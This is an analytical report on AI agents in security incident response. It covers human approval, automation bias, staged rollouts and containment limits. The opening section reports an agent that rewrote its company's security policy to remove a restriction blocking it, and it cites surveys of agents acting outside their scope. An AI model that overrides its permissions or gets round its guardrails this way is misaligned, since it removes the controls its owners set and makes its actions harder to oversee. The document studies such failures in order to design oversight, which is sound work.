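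### The Fortune 50 story

The story of an AI agent that changed a company's security policy comes from George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, who told it on 24 March 2026 in his RSA security conference keynote, *The Crash Test is Over* (RSAC, 2026). In the fullest published version (VentureBeat, 2026), an agent belonging to the chief executive of a Fortune 50 company lacked the permissions it needed to fix a problem, so it changed the security policy to remove the restriction. Its credentials were valid, so it passed every identity check, and the company found the change by accident.

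SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) gives a different account from the same conference. In it, a company gave an agent its security policy, and the agent rewrote the policy to get around the guardrails. The article doesn't mention a chief executive or a Fortune 50 company.

Later accounts made the incident sound more serious. A later VentureBeat article called the action "catastrophic" without describing any damage. Kaspersky cites it as a prime example of the harm that a hallucination could do in an autonomous SOC. But in VentureBeat's account, the agent had correctly identified what was blocking it, so it was not hallucinating, and it was not working for a SOC.

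Nobody has publicly named the company or released a log or statement from it. Kurtz may not have seen the evidence directly either. Conference Intel's *The Crash Test is Over* says the stories came from customers at Davos, but it is an AI-written review of the talk and so is poor evidence for that. CrowdStrike also sells software for monitoring AI agents. The incident is plausible, since an agent with permission to edit a policy can edit it badly, but it is an unverified anecdote and can't support any estimate of how often this happens.

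### AI agents that exceed their authority

Surveys suggest that agents in other jobs often go beyond their instructions. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, which sells security for AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. This includes 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm. TechInformed reports that the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, so the figure doesn't describe businesses in general.

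A second survey, for the agent-security company Zenity, had a similar result. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. All three sponsors sell protection against the problem they measured. An agent that reads a folder it shouldn't have opened would also count as out of scope, though that is much less serious than shutting down a payroll server.

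In EMA's survey, only 32% of respondents could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. About 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Such a company would struggle to find out which machines its agent had isolated by mistake.

Some engineers expect a serious case soon. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) responds to a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea that AI agents should respond first when systems fail and call a person only if they get stuck. Hochstein compares this to automating a control system and argues that AI agents are the most complex software ever built. Tane expects most teams won't adopt the proposal, which may be one reason no such outage has become public.

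### One mistake on every machine

The affected customer recalled nothing like the McAfee failure in about four years of almost daily updates, which works out to one disastrous update in more than a thousand. This low error rate did not limit the damage when an update failed, because the same update reached everyone.

An average can hide this danger. For example, a hypothetical company with 10,000 laptops has a choice of two detectors, each of which wrongly isolates an average of 100 laptops a year. The first makes 100 separate mistakes a year. The second usually makes none, but each year it has a 1% chance of isolating all 10,000 laptops at once. If the IT team can repair 200 laptops a day, it will barely notice the first detector's mistakes, but it would need 50 days to recover if the second isolated every laptop.

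Neither the cost rule nor a precision figure can distinguish the two detectors, unless the measurement happens to include the bad day. A buyer therefore needs to ask how many mistakes a detector makes and what those mistakes have in common, such as a shared update or language model.

Unknown dependencies add to the damage. Google's automation had access to one customer account but presumably had no record of the millions of people who relied on it. A human approver may not have that record either. In November 2026, outages hit several large US banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly applied patches for flaws that AI had discovered. Amit Shah, the founder of an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees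 a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Patching a flaw is different from responding to an attack, but a SOC analyst asked to disable an unfamiliar service account faces the same problem.

### How far staged releases and limits help

The usual reply is that vendors can prevent these failures by releasing each update to a few machines first, limiting how many actions the software takes, and making containment expire automatically, as Defender's device isolation already does.

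Staged release would probably have caught the McAfee fault. eWeek's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* describes this as installing an update on a small selection of machines and watching how they respond before sending it to the rest. The selection has to be large and varied enough to include machines the fault affects. If a fault affects 2% of a company's computers, a random test group of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. With a group of 200, the chance falls to about 2%. The vendor also has to treat missing reports as a warning, because a computer that has lost its network connection can't report a fault.

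Testing updates before a wide release delays protection. One McAfee customer asked for software that would install each update on test machines, wait perhaps four hours and then release it to everyone else. Most computers would lack protection against the newest malware during that wait. The customer also noted that simply waiting for other companies to go first works only while some of them don't wait. John Pescatore, a Gartner analyst, told eWeek that a single incident didn't justify going back to full testing of every update. A vendor can decide who goes first by choosing the test group itself, and CrowdStrike moved to staged releases of this kind after its 2024 outage.

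Staged rollouts only test changes the vendor makes. An AI agent can make a new mistake without any update, for example by misinterpreting an approved data migration or accepting an attacker's false explanation. Its owner should still stage changes to its model or instructions, but must also limit what the agent can do to contain other mistakes.

An hourly limit on actions restricts how many machines a mistake can affect before people stop it. If software may isolate *r* machines an hour and people take *t* hours to notice and stop a mistake, the mistake can affect at most *r* × *t* machines. With a limit of 20 an hour and a three-hour delay, that is 60 machines. Without a limit, software could isolate thousands in the same period. Companies that need hours to stop an agent, as most of EMA's respondents do, should set *r* low enough to keep *r* × *t* acceptable.

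But counting actions inside one company would have helped little in two of these cases. One administrator quoted by TechRadar reported about six blocked accounts, too few to reach any sensible limit. Many unrelated customers had lockouts at the same time, but only Microsoft could easily see that pattern. Vendors therefore need their own limit across all customers. If a detector suddenly fires everywhere just after an update, this limit could pause it and alert a person to check whether the cause is a bad rule or a fast-spreading worm.

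A simple limit would not have prevented Railway's suspension either, because it was a single action. A limit weighted by importance would do better, for example by counting a server that 500 people use as 500 laptops. To set such weights, a company must know who uses each system, and many don't. Some rules need less information. For example, if three servers check everyone's sign-ins, a company can bar the software from isolating more than one at a time.

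Automatic release helps when ending the containment also ends the harm. It suits an isolated laptop, whose owner can then resume work. It would have done little for Railway, where access returned within minutes but the service took longer to recover. Release also requires a working connection to the machine. Defender's isolation keeps a connection to Microsoft's security services open, but McAfee's quarantine cut the connection that the repair needed. Before allowing an automatic action, a company should isolate a test system, release it and measure how long dependent work takes to resume.

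Together, these measures make a repeat of the McAfee failure much less likely. They are a good reason to let software isolate ordinary laptops automatically, but a weaker reason to let it act on shared servers and service accounts, where one permitted action can cause most of the damage.

### What incident reports leave out

A failure that breaks a thousand computers at once is more likely to be reported publicly than one that locks a salesperson out for a morning. Microsoft's figures are consistent with up to about 680 mistaken containments a month, hardly any of which have a public write-up. Many small mistakes may therefore have occurred even though the list of known incidents is short.

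Successful containments are even harder to count. Companies rarely announce that software stopped an intruder on one laptop, and the cases vendors publish are favourable ones. Nobody can observe what the intruder would have done next, so the damage avoided is always an estimate. The harm from waiting for approval is also easy to miss, because if an attack spreads while an approver is asleep, few people would attribute the breach to the approval rule.

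The lack of public cases involving AI incident responders is weak reassurance for a similar reason. If agents had taken 100 unattended containment actions without causing an outage, the true outage rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100, the 95% upper confidence limit. After 100,000 such actions without an outage, the limit would be about 3 in 100,000. No vendor has published how many actions its agents have taken alone, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to reality. Even a published count would help only if customers reliably reported outages.

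## Attack speed and the performance of human approvers

Requiring human approval protects a company only if someone responds before the attack does its damage and can recognise a wrong proposal. An analyst at a desk can often respond quickly enough to stop an intrusion from spreading, but one who is asleep almost never can. Analysts may also miss an AI's mistake. In a randomised trial, those who saw an AI's false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working unaided.

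### Twenty-nine minutes from entry to spread

Security firms often measure an intrusion's speed by its breakout time, the time between an attacker's first access to a system and their move to other machines on the network (IBTimes UK, *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?*). According to CrowdStrike (2026), criminals seeking money took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the average 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attacker began stealing data within four minutes of getting in.

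CrowdStrike's announcement gives an average but no median. A few slow intrusions can pull an average up, so more than half of attackers may have spread in under 29 minutes. By definition, the figure also excludes attackers stopped on the first machine. CrowdStrike sells software and services for stopping intrusions quickly, so it benefits if customers feel short of time.

As a simple model of how long an approver might have to act, suppose breakout times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 29 minutes, so that many are short and a few are very long. The share of attacks that have spread within *t* minutes of entry is then 1 − e^(−*t*/29).

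| Time from entry to containment | Share of attacks that have already spread |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 7% |
| 10 minutes | 29% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 1 hour | 87% |

If software could contain an attack two minutes after entry, waiting eight more minutes for approval would let 22 more attacks in every 100 spread than software acting alone, and waiting an hour would let about 80 more spread. On these assumptions, slow or absent approvers cause most of the harm, and the few minutes a prompt approver needs to think cause relatively little. In Canale's simulation, the median containment times were 8.9 minutes for software and 28.7 minutes for human review, which fall on either side of the divide between prompt and slow responses.

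Attackers' own AI agents may shorten these times further. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports an interview in which Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of intelligence, said that an agent used by Vault Panda, a hacking group linked to China, had run 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. At that rate, the agent could run about 190 commands while an analyst took ten minutes to approve a block. Meyers also said that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 attackers using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before.

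The interview took place at CrowdStrike's own conference, where the broadcaster was a paid media partner. Meyers described whole intrusions that take minutes, but the Vault Panda figure doesn't measure how soon the agent did serious harm. Still, such attacks no longer require much engineering. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) describes a later CrowdStrike report on four groups that used AI agents. Two of them connected their models to hacking tools with fairly simple software and still broke into numerous organisations.

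### A hardened network in fifteen hours

In independent tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run they completed, with no human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network is the institute's hardest test of this kind, and its designers did not plant a way in.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

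| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start.

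These times are for taking over a whole, well-defended network, so they aren't comparable with a 29-minute breakout. An approver would have plenty of time if the defenders' software raised an alarm early, but a test without defenders can't show when that would happen. At the median pace, an attack that began at six in the evening would finish at about 9:25 the next morning, when a day-shift analyst might still be reading the overnight alerts.

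The price may matter more than the speed, because at $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 59 attempts. If attackers obtain models this capable without safeguards, security teams could face many more simultaneous attacks, each of which might need several approvals.

### Five days without an answer

It is much harder to establish how long real approvals take. Canale assumed the length of the human delay, and the researchers in Darktrace's laboratory test deliberately approved nothing. The best-documented real case is an older one that Heinemeyer (2019) describes in *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response*, on Darktrace's blog. An unnamed customer was running Darktrace's response software in human confirmation mode when ransomware got in.

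The attack began when one device downloaded a program from a server that nothing else on the network had contacted. The software proposed blocking the connection. When the device contacted the server again, the software proposed blocking all its outgoing traffic. Nobody approved either block, and the device then made more than 160,000 failed connections to other machines, a sign that the malware was scanning for machines to infect.

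The device was quiet for the next four days and then contacted another suspicious server. A day later, it tried to copy a remote administration tool to 38 machines and put a malicious file on 28 of them. The software proposed restricting the device at 08:03 and a more severe block at 08:43. Again, nobody approved either step in time, and Darktrace eventually saw 40 devices encrypting files.

Heinemeyer, who works for Darktrace, says that in autonomous mode the software would have stopped the attack at the first download. That is plausible, but nobody can check it, and the attacker might have tried another route. The post also doesn't explain why the security team failed to respond. The analysts may never have seen the proposals, or may have thought them mistaken.

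The case is stronger evidence against leaving approval requests unanswered than against human approval itself. An analyst who read the proposals once a day could have acted during the four quiet days, and so could the software if a rule had let it proceed after 24 hours without an objection. In the mode the company had chosen, the software could not act without approval, however long a request went unanswered.

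### What analysts do with an AI's verdict

An approver's quick decision helps only if it is correct. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on AI investigators, reports that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without it. This figure probably comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which found a ratio of 2.7. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent in the trial.

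Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, about a quarter of them with less than a year's experience. Each sorted 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked unaided, with the emails in random order. A group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasoning for each email, with the ones it had flagged placed first. Another 59 got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an AI was involved.

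The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged, both with believable explanations. The table compares the analysts who saw the verdicts with those who worked unaided.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | Saw the verdict | Unaided |
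|---|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious" (wrong) | Missed an attack | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious" (right) | Missed an attack | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious" (wrong) | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious" (right) | Raised a false alarm | 14% | 35% |

Since each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, the threefold claim is based on about 26 people in one group and 9 in the other. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may come from the order of the emails, because the analysts who saw verdicts always saw the wrongly cleared email after all the flagged ones.

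Trusting the agent was also fairly sensible. Bono had told these analysts, accurately, that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, and paid them partly for speed. They earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for correctly passing a harmless one. An analyst relying only on the agent's verdict would have averaged 0.95 points per cleared email by passing them all and 0.2 by flagging them all. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it properly, can therefore be reasonable when the machine is reliable and the queue is long.

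The results are better for "malicious" verdicts, the kind an analyst checks before approving containment. Seeing such a verdict made no statistically significant difference to the analysts' errors, and they spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the unaided group did. Bono concludes that they were not rubber-stamping. But they were not a reliable check on the AI either, since they agreed with 54% of its false "malicious" verdicts. Unaided analysts wrongly flagged 48% of the same emails.

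### A fallible approver in the cost rule

The earlier version of the cost rule for imperfect approvers used *a*, the share of harmless cases that the approver wrongly agrees to contain. Bono's trial gives a rough value of 0.54 for *a*. The analysts in that trial also rejected 12% of the correct "malicious" verdicts. Such mistakes would leave a real attack running, but the rule did not account for them.

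In the invented example of the payroll server on the day before payday, there is a 60% chance that the attack is real. Delay costs $150,000 if it is, and containment costs $600,000 if it isn't. A real attack is also assumed to cost $500,000 if the approver dismisses it.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Software acts at once | $240,000 |
| Wait for an approver who is never wrong | $90,000 |
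| Wait for an approver with the trial's error rates | $244,800 |

The last figure is 0.6 × (0.88 × $150,000 + 0.12 × $500,000) for real attacks, plus 0.4 × 0.54 × $600,000 for false alarms. The approver's mistakes eliminate the $150,000 advantage of waiting. Someone deciding whether to shut down payroll would surely take more care than a paid volunteer sorting emails, so waiting is probably still the better choice here. But that depends on how good the approver is, which few companies measure.

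### Training, overload and empty searches

Studies of other kinds of work suggest that automation bias varies between groups of people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public an identification task with an AI adviser. When the adviser was wrong on easy cases, a predicted 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public followed it. Background in AI made no clear difference. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the result doesn't prove that training halves the bias, and neither group was defending a network.

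Few controlled studies have been done inside SOCs. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study of how 40 participants, including 15 practitioners, would respond to better-calibrated alerts, but postponed it because of limited resources and research ethics requirements. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of 119 records, calls for interfaces that strengthen analysts' judgement instead of bypassing it.

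There is more evidence that analysts are overloaded, although most of it is self-reported. Antipov cites a survey of 1,450 security professionals by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection. Their organisations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unhandled. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, gives a similar daily total and cites a SANS survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep up. At five minutes each, 3,000 alerts would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts.

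AI is adding to analysts' workload. AI agents now trigger leads for CrowdStrike's threat hunters at 2.5 times the rate that people do, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026 and that 94.1% of them were noise. These figures are a poor guide to SOCs in general, but employees' own AI tools could plausibly produce many such harmless alerts.

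This overload need not delay approval requests, because there are far fewer of them than alerts. In Canale's simulation, the software isolated only about 16 machines or accounts a day. A company that puts such requests in the same queue as 3,000 alerts creates a delay it could avoid by sending the requests straight to the phone of whoever is on call.

When requests are few, the difficulty is staying attentive. If 99% of the software's proposals are correct and an approver sees 16 a day, a wrong one arrives about once every six days. An approver who accepts everything will be right 99% of the time and will have little practice at rejecting proposals. As the software improves, the approver has less to do and finds it harder to pay attention.

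A second AI may not be a good substitute for a human approver. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five AI approaches on the same 1,247 alerts, and all five missed the same 26 attacks. Depending on the approach, a log search came back empty in 97 to 208 of the 225 investigations of real attacks. A new method that made the AI search more thoroughly before closing an alert caught 23 of the 26 missed attacks. An approver should at least be able to see which searches found nothing, because an empty search is weak evidence that no attack occurred if the relevant log never arrived.

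### The argument over removing approval

The main argument for removing human approval is speed. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and remediate threats at machine speed. In CrowdStrike's announcement, Meyers says security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win".

Speed is a good argument for automatic containment but a much weaker one for automatic remediation. Once software has isolated the clerk's laptop, the attacker can't use it to reach other machines, so waiting an hour to wipe it does little extra harm. The argument is also weaker during office hours, if an analyst can answer in a couple of minutes.

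Scale is another reason not to require human approval for every action, because nobody can meaningfully approve thousands of actions a day. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), which is about supervising AI agents of all kinds, says that companies will soon deploy them by the thousand and that human approval isn't always advisable. Bono proposes, more specifically, that software should close the emails it judges harmless without showing them to analysts, because analysts mostly agree with those judgments.

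Automatically closing the emails that the agent judges harmless would save a lot of time. With the harmless emails removed, analysts using the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as unaided analysts, or about three times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. But even if analysts usually agree with the agent, they would still catch some of its mistakes. Of every 100 attacks that the agent wrongly cleared, analysts who saw its verdict would catch about 54 and unaided analysts about 83, while automatic closing would catch none.

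Antipov would let AI investigate independently but would put even stricter limits on its power to block systems, lock out staff or close investigations. The main reason is that many companies have no reliable record of business context, such as what each machine does, who is responsible for it and what would happen if it stopped, or of which changes their administrators have approved. Without a record of those changes, software can't distinguish an approved installation from an attack when a new program appears on ten servers at once.

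People often don't know these things either, as those who approved badly applied patches found. Their advantage is that they can call the finance department and ask. The call takes several minutes, so it is worth making for a payroll server but rarely for a laptop. If the answer is always the same, the company can write it down once and let software use it.

Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, argues that an AI that reaches verdicts quickly needs stronger evidence before it closes an alert. His example is the 2023 breach of 3CX, which makes business phone software. Hackers hid malware in a genuine 3CX update. An alert about a properly signed update from a known supplier looks very much like a false alarm, and the quickest verdict would be to dismiss it.

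Goldfarb (2026) worries in *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?* that relying too much on AI could erode the critical thinking teams need when there is no playbook. This is a good reason to have analysts investigate some incidents themselves, but a poor reason to require approval for every isolation, because approving 16 isolations a day gives analysts little practice at investigating.

Accountability is the other common reason for keeping a person involved, because a named approver gives managers, customers and regulators someone to question. But it is unfair, and not very useful, to hold an analyst responsible for a decision made in 30 seconds on evidence an AI selected. Responsibility for routine containment fits better with the manager who signs the policy on pre-authorised actions, because that manager has weeks to consider the policy and the power to change it.

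### Acting first, waiting for a veto and asking only about irreversible steps

Several arrangements fall between requiring approval and removing people entirely. One is to let software act first and have a person review the action soon afterwards. This stops the attack at once and limits how long any mistake lasts. If wrongly isolating a laptop for four hours costs $500, and the cost grows steadily over that time, a review that releases it after 15 minutes would cut the cost to about $31.

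The reviewer may accept the mistake, as more than half of Bono's analysts accepted false accusations. But a reviewer has evidence that an approver lacks, because a wrongly isolated employee will usually complain. Reviewing actions afterwards therefore suits laptops and personal accounts. It suits service accounts less well, and it comes too late for a server whose shutdown does its damage in the first few minutes.

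A veto window delays containment. Suppose software could contain an attack two minutes after entry but waits another five minutes for a possible veto. In the exponential model, about 15 more attacks in every 100 would spread. If a qualified person is available 60% of the time and recognises 46% of wrong proposals, as in Bono's trial, the window would prevent about 28% of wrongful containments. When the chance of a real attack is 60%, the delay is worthwhile only if wrongful containment does more than about four-fifths as much harm as letting an attack spread. A window is therefore not worthwhile for the clerk's laptop but could be for the payroll server.

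With a window, the company must also decide in advance what the software does if nobody responds. For most laptops it should go ahead, but for the payroll server just before payday it might call a second person first. Either would have been better than the arrangement in Darktrace's ransomware case, where unanswered proposals accumulated for five days.

If an organisation requires approval only for irreversible actions, it asks people less often, and about decisions that can usually wait. Wiping a laptop or deleting a mailbox is rarely urgent once the machine or account is contained. The approver can take half an hour to check the original records and call the owner.

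Closing an alert is often hard to reverse in practice, because although anyone can reopen it, nobody has a reason to. In Bono's trial, seeing the AI's verdict did the most harm when the AI had wrongly cleared an email, raising the analysts' error rate by 29 percentage points. A company that requires approval for isolation but lets AI close alerts freely is using its approvers where they are less useful. It could instead have analysts check a share of the closed alerts without seeing the AI's verdict, concentrating on those about important systems. A purely random sample would have to be very large, because if one closed alert in 1,000 is a real attack, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one.

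Companies can also test their approvers as Bono did, by occasionally planting a wrong proposal and blocking the command if somebody approves it. Fifty such tests over a year would estimate *a* to within about 14 percentage points. They would also give approvers a regular reason to say no and let the company record how long each answer took.
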